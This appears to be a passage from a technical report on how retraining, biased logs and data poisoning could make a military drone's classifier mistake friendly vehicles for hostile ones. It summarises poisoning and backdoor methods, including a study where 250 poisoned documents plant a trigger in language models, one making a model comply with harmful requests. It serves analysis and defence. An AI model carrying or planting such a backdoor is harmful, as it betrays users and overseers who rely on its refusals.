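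A saboteur with access to the labels would try to concentrate the errors. Honest mistakes can also cluster, because an analyst who doesn't recognise an ally's new vehicle will probably mislabel it again the next day. Poisoning experiments have directly measured how little data an attacker needs in practice.

### Altered vehicles with the wrong label

When an altered input gets the wrong label, who is in danger depends on the direction of the error. If an analyst mistakenly labels the disguised enemy friendly, one update lowers its hostile probability from 12% to 10% and the real friendly vehicle's from 1.8% to 1.6%. The model will miss more enemies, but its false-hostile rate will fall.

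This route raises the false-hostile rate only if the altered object is friendly. Computer security researchers often have no reason to study that case. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) leaves it out because the honest author of a program has no interest in having it flagged as malicious. In war, a third party does have an interest in getting friendly forces labelled hostile. Smoke or debris might hide a vehicle's markings, for instance, or someone with access to the archive might alter the stored pictures.

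If the marking is hidden and the model mistakes the vehicle's outline for an enemy hull, the score is 2 and the hostile probability is 88%. A system that uses pseudo-labels then records the vehicle as hostile. One update on this record has little effect, because the model's prediction is already close to the label, with an error of only 0.12. The hostile probability for an ordinary friendly vehicle rises from 1.8% to 1.9%. A single self-labelled mistake therefore changes the model much less than a human labelling mistake does, and the concern is the effect of many rounds.

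Automatic labelling by similarity can still label friendly forces as hostile. Thakur and colleagues gave each altered picture the label of the most similar originals, a method called k-nearest neighbours. This suits their attacks, which change a picture only slightly, so the closest match is usually the original. Repainting a tank is a larger change, and the closest match to a captured tank in friendly paint might well be a picture of the same tank in enemy service, labelled "hostile".

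### A log with too few friendly vehicles

The choice of which recordings to keep can also distort a model. Suppose 10,020 vehicles with the friendly marking pass beneath the drone, and 20 of them, or 0.2%, are disguised enemies. The unit saves all 20 enemy encounters, because they were alarming, but only 50 of the 10,000 friendly passes. In the training data, 20 of the 70 marked vehicles, or 28.6%, are hostile. A model that learns this rate overestimates the chance that a marked vehicle is hostile by a factor of about 140.

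Keeping every rare case is a sound method as long as researchers correct for the overrepresentation. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend it for the study of war. Their example has 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. Researchers who keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs can save up to 99% of their variable costs and lose little precision.

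The usual correction is reweighting. The 50 friendly recordings stand for 10,000 vehicles, so each stands for 200. Engineers multiply the loss on each friendly recording by 200 during training and leave the loss on each hostile one unchanged.

(20 × 1) / (20 × 1 + 50 × 200) = 20 / 10,020 = 0.2%

Alternatively, they can train on the log as it stands and correct the model afterwards. *Rare Events*, a set of online statistics notes, explains that in logistic regression an unbalanced sample distorts only the constant b. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3, from b divides the odds by 200, so odds of 20 to 50 become 20 to 10,000, the true rate. The software company SAS says that the two methods are not equivalent, and that weighting seems to do better when the model's form doesn't match reality.

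The formula's prediction was about right in a medical study. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to predict whether a tumour was malignant, using data from 2,695 women, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour. For one version, the researchers discarded benign cases at random until the two groups were equal in size. This made malignant cases 4.2 times as common relative to benign ones, so b should be too high by the logarithm of 4.2, or 1.44. On separate test patients, the model's scores were too high by 1.50, with a margin of error from 1.28 to 1.72.

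Clinical studies also suggest that discarding common cases has little benefit. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, compared models trained on original and artificially balanced versions of ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing generally did not improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, with one exception in intensive care, and it often made the predicted probabilities much worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that the damage from discarding common cases grows steeply with the imbalance, which is 500 to 1 in the drone's case. At a ratio of 70 to 1, it identifies the small number of remaining examples as the main problem.

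### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the 50 friendly recordings are a random sample of the 10,000. King and Zeng warn against comparing groups that researchers have selected in different ways. In their example, a study takes its liver cancer patients from one hospital and its healthy people from the whole country. The two groups differ in how readily people seek medical care, and a model may detect that difference instead of the disease. A drone log would have the same flaw if the hostile recordings came from night fighting and the friendly ones from a depot at noon. Reweighting could not fix this, because it only changes how much each recording counts.

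Weighting also can't help with a kind of vehicle that is missing from the log. Suppose that 1 friendly truck in 100 looks from the air as if it had an enemy hull. A random sample of 50 friendly trucks has about a 60% chance of including none of them. The training data would then contain enemy hulls only under the label "hostile", with no friendly examples for the weight of 200 to apply to. If the sample includes one, that single picture counts as 200 trucks, so the estimate depends heavily on whether such a truck happens to be sampled.

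How well reweighting works also depends on the type of model. It works well in logistic regression with overlapping groups, but image classifiers are usually deep networks, which are large enough to fit nearly any training set. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influence such networks early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can separate the training examples. Roughly, once a network classifies every training picture correctly, further training can push all the losses towards zero, and a loss close to zero stays small even when multiplied by 200. Some common training techniques restored part of the effect, but gave engineers no clear way to set its size.

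Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reproduced it in image networks. Correcting the scores after training avoids this problem, but it doesn't always work either. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the standard formula can produce poor probabilities in models built from decision trees. An army using either correction would need to check the result against friendly vehicles in their true proportions. It could calculate the correction only if someone had counted the passes that the drone didn't save.

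### Evidence from radar on shortcuts

The logistic example assumes that the model has a hull feature and uses it. A real network may instead learn a wrong rule from any feature that separates the classes in its training data, which researchers call a shortcut. The shortcut can even be outside the vehicle, such as the ground around it.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used MSTAR, a dataset of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these images still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy without the vehicle was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An earlier paper, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of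 Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), traces the effect in MSTAR to the brightness and texture of the background, which happen to vary with the type of vehicle.

A classifier that relies on this kind of shortcut seems accurate until conditions change. When Shaya trained the network on two simple landscapes and tested it on three cluttered ones, it recognised 22.8% of the vehicles in full pictures and 30.8% when shown only the vehicle, because the background had become misleading. Similarly, if most hostile trucks in a drone's training log stood beside the same kind of tree line, that background would make friendly trucks parked there later look more hostile.

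A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images still relied on the background, and did so more than one first trained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out of MSTAR images, it scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the other network. Both scored 99.1% on complete images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference.

Another of Shaya's experiments more closely resembles training on a log that lacks friendly vehicles. The network learned 30 vehicle types from two radar angles, 15° and 60° above the horizontal, and another 10 types from 15° only. Every type had the same number of pictures. At 60°, the network recognised the 10 missing types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures from that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the missing types' pictures to one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°. Shaya attributes this to the network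 treating the look of the angle itself as a sign of those 30 types.

If the 30 types were hostile vehicles and the 10 were friendly ones, the result could be fratricide. A unit that adds hostile footage from a new angle without matching friendly footage could make its model worse at recognising friends from that angle than if it had added nothing. The experiment had no friendly or hostile labels and no enemy, and the effect almost disappeared when the gap between the angles was 15° instead of 45°. Even so, it shows that the effect can occur when the labels are correct and each class has the same number of pictures, in which case reweighting by class would change nothing.

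### Missed enemies and the false-hostile rate

Even with a well-trained model, someone has to choose how probable it must be that a vehicle is hostile before the system reports it as hostile. If the report leads to an attack, reporting makes sense when p × M > (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the vehicle is hostile, M is the harm of missing an enemy and F is the harm of attacking a friend. This means that p must be larger than F / (F + M). A threshold of 0.8 is right for someone who considers a fratricide four times as bad as a missed enemy. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain medical thresholds the same way, noting that treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

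This reasoning works only if the probabilities are right, and the biased log makes them wrong. Suppose the camera reports an enemy hull for 18 of the 20 disguised enemies and, by mistake, for 100 of the 10,000 friendly vehicles. The table compares the true probabilities with those a model would learn, on average, from the log with 20 hostile and 50 friendly recordings.

| Marked vehicles (illustration) | Enemies | Friends | True hostile probability | Probability learned from the log |
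|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera sees an enemy hull | 18 | 100 | 15% | 97% |
| Camera sees no enemy hull | 2 | 9,900 | 0.02% | 4% |

With correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.8, the drone reports none of these vehicles, so it misses all 20 enemies but endangers no friends. With the uncorrected probabilities and the same threshold, it reports every vehicle in the first row, catching 18 enemies and flagging 100 friendly vehicles. The false-hostile rate among marked vehicles rises from 0% to 1%. The threshold on the screen is still 80%, but the effective threshold has fallen to about 2% because the log inflates the odds 200 times. A commander who had agreed to risk one friend for every four enemies would now be risking 50 friends for each enemy among vehicles just above the threshold.

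Both outcomes are bad, since 20 disguised trucks that nobody stops may kill many people. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better view of the hull reduces both. If the camera mistook the hulls of only 4 in every 10,000 friendly vehicles for enemy hulls, rather than 100 in every 10,000, a marked vehicle with an apparent enemy hull would be hostile 82% of the time, and the drone could report it at a threshold of 0.8.

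Grosse and colleagues' malware experiment shows the same trade-off with real data and correct labels. They raised the share of malicious programs in each training batch from 10% to 50%, using the same type of network. The share of malware missed fell from 17.18% to 6.37%, while false alarms on harmless programs rose from 0.32% to 3.96%. Across their other networks, a higher share of malware generally meant more false alarms, though not always.

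Grosse and colleagues also retrained networks on disguised malware labelled as malicious, mixed with harmless programs, which is very close to what the drone's engineers would do. With 100 disguised samples, the share of malware that could evade one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose as high as 79%. They published the retrained networks' rate of missed malware but not their rate of false alarms, which is the rate that matters most to friendly forces.

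In the tumour study, changing the threshold had about the same effect as changing the mix of training data. At a threshold of 50%, the ordinary model detected 31% of malignant tumours and raised false alarms on 4% of benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant cases in the training set, and balancing the training data both raised detection to roughly 70% to 75% and false alarms to 22% to 26%. A threshold change is a visible decision that someone can reverse, but changing the mix of training data has a similar effect without anyone having to approve it as a decision about risk.

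### When the disguise is perfect

All of these remedies need a feature that still distinguishes hostile vehicles from friendly ones. If the enemy drives captured friendly trucks with friendly markings and behaves like a friendly convoy, an enemy vehicle is as likely as a friendly one to produce any given picture x, so P(x | hostile) = P(x | friendly). Because a classifier receives only x, it labels the same share of both groups as hostile whatever rule it applies, so its false-hostile rate among these vehicles equals the share of enemies it catches.

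In the example with 10,020 vehicles, reporting all of them catches the 20 enemy vehicles and flags 10,000 friendly ones. Reporting a random half catches about 10 enemy vehicles and flags about 5,000 friendly ones. The ratio stays at 500 friendly vehicles for each enemy vehicle, and neither a larger network nor more pictures from the same camera would improve it.

Retraining is most dangerous in this case, because the model can learn only the proportion of hostile recordings in the log. With 20 hostile and 50 friendly recordings, it gives every vehicle with the friendly marking a 28.6% probability of being hostile. That is below the 80% threshold, so the drone reports none of them as hostile. If the unit had saved only 4 friendly recordings, the probability would be 20 in 24, or 83%, and the drone would report them all as hostile.

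Only information from outside the picture, such as a reply to a radio signal or a position report, can then distinguish friend from enemy. This puts some of the burden of identification on the friendly forces. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar effect among people who change their behaviour to get past a classifier, such as loan applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines a classifier's "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must incur to obtain it. When an institution raises its requirements to keep out imitators, genuine applicants have to meet them too. Similarly, a friendly crew might need an encrypted transponder that works every time, which the Tornado's did not.

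## How much can an attacker change by corrupting training data?

The disguised trucks in the drone example change the model whether or not the enemy intends them to. An enemy that does intend to change the model has a harder task, because it must choose examples for their effect on a model that engineers will train later. Researchers treat data poisoning as a two-level problem. At the lower level, engineers fit the model to everything in the training set. At the upper level, the attacker looks for examples that will cause the trained model to make the error the attacker wants.

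Upper level: choose P so that G(θ) is as large as possible.

Lower level: θ minimises the sum of L(f(x), y) over D and P together.

D is the clean data, P is the attacker's examples, and θ is the weights that training produces. As before, L is the loss, f(x) is the model's score and y is the label. G measures how well the trained model's behavior matches what the attacker wants. For the drone, G could be the false-hostile rate, or the score the model gives to one type of allied truck.

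To judge a candidate P, the attacker has to train a model on it or predict what training would do. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this formula and calls a direct solution intractable for neural networks, because every small improvement to P requires working back through an entire training run. Published attacks therefore take shortcuts. Much of the disagreement about the danger of poisoning is over whether those shortcuts still work when engineers train differently from how the attacker expected.

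The two-feature drone model is small enough that we can find by trial how many updates an attacker needs to push an ordinary friendly vehicle's hostile probability past the 0.8 threshold. Each update here uses only one of the attacker's examples. If the attacker can label a picture of a friendly vehicle "hostile", nine updates are enough. If it can only disguise its own vehicles, which analysts then label correctly, it needs nearly 300, because each update changes the model less as the model learns to recognise the disguise. Adding 49 correctly labelled friendly vehicles to every update, which already protected against the disguise, also protects against the wrong label. The friendly vehicle's hostile probability then rises only from 1.8% to 2%.

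### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

In that calculation, the cost of the attack varied about thirtyfold depending on the attacker's access. Published success rates likewise depend heavily on the goals, knowledge, access and budget that researchers give the attacker.

An attacker may want to cause more errors everywhere, cause errors on chosen objects, or plant a backdoor. The direction of the error also matters, since an attack that hides enemies may be useless for getting friendly forces shot at. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and weights and can test the attack on an exact copy. A black-box attacker has to test it on a substitute model, and it may not work on the real one. A wartime enemy would usually have only black-box access, unless it captured a drone or the army had built its classifier on a published network.

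Access means what the attacker is able to change. Any enemy can change how its own vehicles look, but changing stored pictures or labels requires an insider or a break-in.

The attacker's budget is the number of examples it can supply and how far it may alter each one. Researchers often give the number as a percentage of the training set, which can mislead if the size of the set isn't also given. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked.

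### Altering every picture

Fowl and colleagues tested an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the clean pictures, then turned every picture into an adversarial example against that network. No colour value changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and each picture kept its correct label. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. One network design scored 94.56% on unaltered test pictures after training on the clean data, but 6.25% after training on the altered data, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same strength only lowered accuracy to 90.52%.

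The difference arises because the alterations can include patterns that networks associate with another class. For example, an adversarial example made from an image of a dog can include faint cat patterns. A network that trains on it under the label "dog" starts to treat those patterns as signs of a dog and then classifies real cats as dogs.

Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the altered pictures but giving each one the label that the first network had assigned to it, so the altered dog became a "cat". Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, even though a person would call the new labels wrong. Engineers can't use this as a repair, because they have neither the attacker's first network nor the clean data needed to train one like it.

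The drone's error is the same, with "hostile" in place of "dog" and "friendly" in place of "cat". A network trained on correctly labelled pictures of hostile vehicles that contain friendly-looking patterns would learn to classify unaltered friendly vehicles as hostile. The experiment is strong evidence that correct labels alone don't prevent this.

However, this attack requires altering far more of the training data than a battlefield enemy could. When 10% of the training pictures were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean pictures alone. The altered pictures added little, but they did no damage. Fowl and colleagues also found that adversarial training brought accuracy back to 83.01% on a fully altered set, while six other defences all left it below 25%.

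In a test on face recognition, researchers altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect from recognition, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. An attacker may therefore not need to alter most of the archive if it can alter most of the pictures of one class. For an ally's new vehicle with six recordings in the log, that would mean altering no more than six.

### One picture with the right label

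Targeted poisoning can succeed with a single poisoned training picture if the engineers retrain only part of the network. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) named clean-label poisoning and gave the first clear account of how it works in deep networks. The attacker in the paper wants the model to misclassify one particular picture, the target, without altering it.

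In the drone's terms, the target t could be a picture of a friendly truck. The attacker starts from a picture s of a hostile vehicle and searches for a new picture x that makes this sum small:

‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − s‖²

Here g(x) is the network's internal description of the picture x, the list of numbers it computes just before its final decision. The first part of the sum is small when this description is close to that of the friendly truck. The second part is small when x still looks like the hostile vehicle to a person, and β sets the balance between the two. An honest analyst correctly labels x "hostile". Retraining moves the decision boundary to put x on the hostile side, and the friendly truck ends up there too because its internal description is nearly the same.

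In the experiment, the researchers took a network already trained on a large photo collection and retrained only its last layer, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They repeated this 1,099 times with different targets, and the attack worked every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues credit a similar attack from 2017, which succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Their own attack never failed partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one.

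When the researchers let every layer retrain, an attack with a single poisoned picture failed. Retraining changed the early layers so that they represented the poison like any other picture in its class, and the target's classification did not change. The researchers then made 50 poisons from 50 different starting pictures and laid a faint copy of the target over each one. This got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. In a separate test with aircraft, the attack succeeded on 70% of the pictures the network had been least confident about and 53% of randomly chosen ones. By analogy, an unusual allied vehicle that the drone already identifies with little confidence would be an easier target than a standard truck.

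Shafahi and colleagues compare this kind of poisoning to adversarial training. The retrained network becomes better at recognising disguised members of one class, but as a side effect it misclassifies an unaltered picture from the other. The drone's engineers face the same trade-off when they retrain on disguised trucks, although in Shafahi's attack a computer search designed the disguises and no camera had to photograph them.

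### Later tests of the attack

Three years later, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this attack and several others under common conditions. Tom Goldstein worked on both this study and the original attack. The team first stayed close to the original set-up, then changed one thing at a time, running 100 trials for each test.

| Test of the 2018 attack | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Close to the original set-up, 50 poisons | 92% |
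| More usual training method, with random flips and crops of the pictures | 51% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | Below 20% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% |

Some of the supposedly clean pictures also looked badly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat. The researchers then set a common benchmark that limited alterations to 8 steps in 255. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 22% of the time when engineers retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew, and 7% when the attacker didn't know the network. When engineers trained the whole network from scratch on a set with 500 poisons, the attack succeeded 1.33% of the time.

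For a drone, the most important result is probably that the attack usually fails when the picture is mirrored. Researchers have suggested that this kind of poisoning could make a vision system miss a particular type of car, but a camera never records a vehicle exactly the same way twice. An attack that usually fails on a mirrored picture is unlikely to work when the angle and light have changed and the vehicle is muddy.

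Newer attacks, however, did better on the same benchmark. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when only the last layer of a known network was retrained, but only 8.5% of the time when the network was unknown. Witches' Brew reached 26% against networks trained from scratch. An army's exposure therefore depends partly on how it updates its model. Retraining only the last layer of a public network on a small batch of field pictures is cheap and quick, but it is close to the conditions in which these attacks work best.

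### Triggers and the number of poisoned examples

A backdoor should work even when the picture changes, because any input with the trigger should set it off. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a clean-label version that used 500 altered training pictures, each with a three-by-three-pixel patch in one corner. The attack succeeded in 86% of attempts under conditions close to the original study's, but in only 1% on the from-scratch CIFAR-10 benchmark. Larger patches worked better but are easier to notice.

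Backdoors in language models have proved much more reliable when the attacker can write the poisoned examples freely. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

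The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model and so closer to field retraining. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

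In the drone calculation, however, 49 clean vehicles were enough to outweigh one mislabelled one. The two-feature model suggests a reason for the difference. The clean vehicles kept the hostile probability at 2% because the mislabelled vehicle looked the same as them. Suppose the mislabelled vehicle also has a symbol on its roof, and the model has a weight for this symbol that starts at 0. After 30 updates, the model gives friendly vehicles with the symbol an 84% probability of being hostile, while the probability for those without it has fallen to 0.4%. The clean pictures can't correct the symbol's weight because none of them contains the symbol. More clean data can weaken a false association with the friendly marking, which appears throughout the data, but it has much less effect on an association with something that appears only in the poisoned examples.

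Real networks don't separate features this neatly. In another test, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a product. They also warn that teaching a model more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned examples than teaching it to produce gibberish. The study used unlabelled documents and no images. A drone's training set is far smaller than a language model's, so an analyst has a much better chance of noticing 250 strange pictures in it.

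A backdoor is also an awkward way to cause fratricide, because the trigger has to be on the friendly vehicle. The enemy must either put it there or choose something that friendly vehicles will carry anyway. Using a backdoor to hide the enemy's own trucks is easier, because the enemy can paint the trigger on them.

### Malware with right and wrong labels

The experiments so far fix the labels in advance. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) varied the labels, which makes it one of the most useful studies for judging field retraining. Košťál and Jureček used existing tools to alter tens of thousands of real malicious programs so that detectors would classify them as harmless. They then added some of these disguised programs to the training data of a new detector and measured the evasion rate, which is the share of other disguised programs that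 got past it.

The researchers varied the share of disguised programs in the training data from 0.1% to 20%, and the share of those programs wrongly labelled "harmless" from none to all. The wrong labels represent faulty pseudo-labels from another detector that some of the disguises also fool. The researchers trained a separate detector for each combination, 99 for each of two datasets.

In the first dataset, which groups malware by family, the evasion rate was 26.1% with no added programs. It rose to 92.8% when disguised programs made up 0.5% of the training data and all of them were mislabelled. When none or only 10% of them were mislabelled, evasion generally fell below 26.1%, so the additions acted as adversarial training. When 20% or more were mislabelled, evasion clearly rose, even when disguised programs made up only 0.1% of the training data. With 20% of those mislabelled, the mislabelled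 files were 0.02% of the training data.

The second dataset groups malware by type and is more varied. Its evasion rate started much higher, at 72.9%. Adding disguised programs still helped when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, and partly helped at 30%, but did harm beyond that. An army that lets a model label its field data would therefore want to know how accurately the model labels disguised vehicles, because it could fail on these even if its average accuracy is excellent.

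Ordinary testing would not have revealed the damage. The researchers measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the first dataset, the detector with 92.8% evasion scored 0.9960, the same as the detector without poison.

The error in this experiment runs the opposite way from the drone's, because the poison makes hostile programs look harmless. The loss formula treats the two classes alike, so friendly vehicles labelled "hostile" could plausibly do similar damage in the other direction, but the study did not test this. It does offer some evidence that correctly labelled disguises cause few false alarms on ordinary harmless programs, as in the drone calculation with plenty of friendly vehicles. With all labels correct, the F1 score in the first dataset never fell below 0.9959, which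 works out to at most about 8 false alarms for every 1,000 malicious programs caught. The result doesn't cover harmless programs that resemble the disguised ones, the counterpart of a friendly truck in the disputed paint.

The exact figures warrant caution. The first dataset has little variety, and its detector caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second. The same tools also made the disguised programs used for poisoning and testing, so a real attacker with a new tool might see a smaller effect.

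### A Marine Corps comparison of disguise and poison

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps major, compares the cost of evasion with that of poisoning. Its scenario comes from a French proposal to recognise military vehicles with a model trained on publicly available pictures. An attacker could poison the model by putting altered but correctly tagged pictures online for the developers to collect, or evade it by changing the camouflage or outline of its own vehicles.

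The simulation was much simpler and contained no vehicles. Strom generated two clusters of 1,000 points each on a flat plane and used a classifier that separates them with a straight line, based on each cluster's average and spread. The attacker knew everything about the data and the classifier. In one version, the attacker moved the target point until it crossed the line, as in an evasion attack. In the other, the attacker instead moved a single training point until the line shifted past the target. Over 10,000 trials, the training point had to move 164.9 times as far as the target point on average.

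A gap of this size is expected, since moving 1 point out of 1,000 shifts the cluster's average by only a thousandth of the distance the point moves. The poisoned classifier was also only 77.5% as accurate as before, so the attack, unlike the clean-label attacks on deep networks, would have been easy to notice. Strom found that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data, not the actual points, was at a considerable disadvantage.

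The ratio of 165 doesn't carry over to cameras and real trucks, where pictures have thousands of dimensions and networks draw much more flexible boundaries. But the comparison still suggests that disguise probably takes less effort than poisoning for a single deception on a single day. Poisoning becomes worth the effort if the error persists and affects vehicles that the enemy never touched, or if it can build up across successive updates.

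### How the attacks compare

The table lists the main experiments. The last column is a judgement of how closely each one resembles an enemy's attempt to raise the drone's false-hostile rate through field retraining.

| Experiment | Access needed | Poisoned share | Effect | Realism for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, altered photographs | Alter every training picture; labels stay correct | 100% | Accuracy falls from 94.56% to 6.25% | Low for a whole archive; higher for one rare vehicle type |
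| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer retrained | Add one correctly labelled picture; know the network | 1 in 1,801 (0.06%) | The chosen picture is misclassified every time | Low to moderate; needs a known network and a fixed picture |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers retrained | Add 50 correctly labelled pictures; know the network | About 0.1% | About 60% success on the chosen picture | Low, for the same reasons |
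| Schwarzschild and colleagues, trained from scratch | Add 500 slightly altered pictures | 1% | 1.33% success for the 2018 attack, 26% for Witches' Brew | Low to moderate; the test is stricter, but the target is still one picture |
| Souly and colleagues, language models | Add 250 documents; show the trigger during use | 0.00016% for the largest model | Gibberish after the trigger | Low; text only, and friendly vehicles would have to carry the trigger |
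| Košťál and Jureček, disguised malware | Get disguised files into the data under wrong labels | 0.5% | Evasion rises from 26.1% to 92.8% | Moderate where a model supplies the labels; the error runs the other way |
| Strom, simulated points | Move one training point; know all the data | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | Accuracy falls to 77.5% of its earlier level | Low; a simulation with two dimensions |

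## What happens when a model's own errors enter its next training set?

In the last step of the five-step loop, the harmful examples come from the model's own pseudo-labels rather than from someone outside the system, as in the poisoning experiments. The model's decisions also affect which facts people find out. When a missile destroys a friendly vehicle that the drone reported as hostile, the crew may be dead and nobody may ever examine the wreck.

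### Labels supplied by the model

Semi-supervised learning, a common way of using pseudo-labels, starts with a few examples that people have labelled and many more that nobody has. Carlini (2021) explains in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that the leading methods all use the current model to pseudo-label the unlabelled pictures. One method accepts a pseudo-label once the model's confidence reaches 95%. The best methods came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training with a hundredth of the labels.

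Carlini's attack exploits the way these labels spread from one picture to the next. The attacker can't write labels but can put pictures online where developers will collect them. The attacker picks a target picture and a labelled picture from the class the model should wrongly assign to it, then uploads a series of blends that gradually change from the labelled picture to the target. The model labels the first blend correctly because it is almost identical to the labelled picture. The second blend is almost identical to the first, so it gets the same label, and this continues until the wrong label reaches the target.

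In Carlini's experiments, an attacker could make the model misclassify chosen pictures by poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures, whereas comparable clean-label attacks on labelled data needed 1%. The attacker knew the training method and part of the labelled data. More accurate methods were easier to attack, so Carlini doubts that better training will solve the problem.

An enemy can't physically reproduce a half-faded picture, but it could add friendly markings to its own trucks a little at a time, so that each week's pictures differed only slightly from the last. This scenario is hypothetical, and Carlini tested only the digital version. Analysts could prevent the attack by checking every unlabelled picture, but that would bring back the work that unlabelled data was meant to save.

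### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court can learn whether a defendant it released before trial returned without committing another offence, but not what a detained defendant would have done. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain selective labels, which are outcomes observable only after one of the possible decisions. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) examines the problem in a system that is repeatedly retrained. In each period, the system fits a classifier to its data, makes predictions, and receives labels only for the cases it predicted to be positive, such as borrowers it expected to repay. If it turns down an applicant who would have repaid, it receives no label that would reveal the mistake.

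As with that applicant, it is hard to learn afterwards whether a vehicle destroyed as hostile was in fact friendly. A friendly truck that the drone correctly ignores drives home, where its own side can count it. The most dangerous errors, which are attacks on friendly vehicles, are therefore the hardest to find.

Suppose 1,000 friendly vehicles pass beneath the drone and it reports 30 of them as hostile, a false-hostile rate of 3%. Strikes destroy 24 of the 30, nobody examines the wrecks, and the log keeps all 24 as confirmed enemies. Analysts identify the other 6 as friendly. The unit therefore knows of 976 friendly vehicles, 6 of them misreported as hostile, so its records show a false-hostile rate of 0.6%. Retraining on this log would put 24 wrong labels into the training set of a model that appears to be doing well.

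Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test predictions of neurological recovery, because treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can bias the estimate of its performance.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that, even when a model's predictions have no effect on outcomes, retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on everyone would produce. The proof uses a constructed example, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

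### When does the error grow?

A short formula shows that whether an error dies out can depend on the rate of correction. Let e(now) be the current model's false-hostile rate and e(next) be that rate after the next retraining.

e(next) = e0 + g(1 − c) × e(now)

Here e0 is the error rate without feedback, which could come from the enemy's disguises, for instance. c is the share of errors that people correct before training, and g measures how strongly the uncorrected errors raise the next model's error rate. The table assumes e0 = 1% and g = 3. The value of g in particular was not measured in any real system.

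| Errors corrected (c) | g(1 − c) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.39% | 1.42% | Settles at 1.43% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% | Settles at 10% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 8.1% | Keeps rising |

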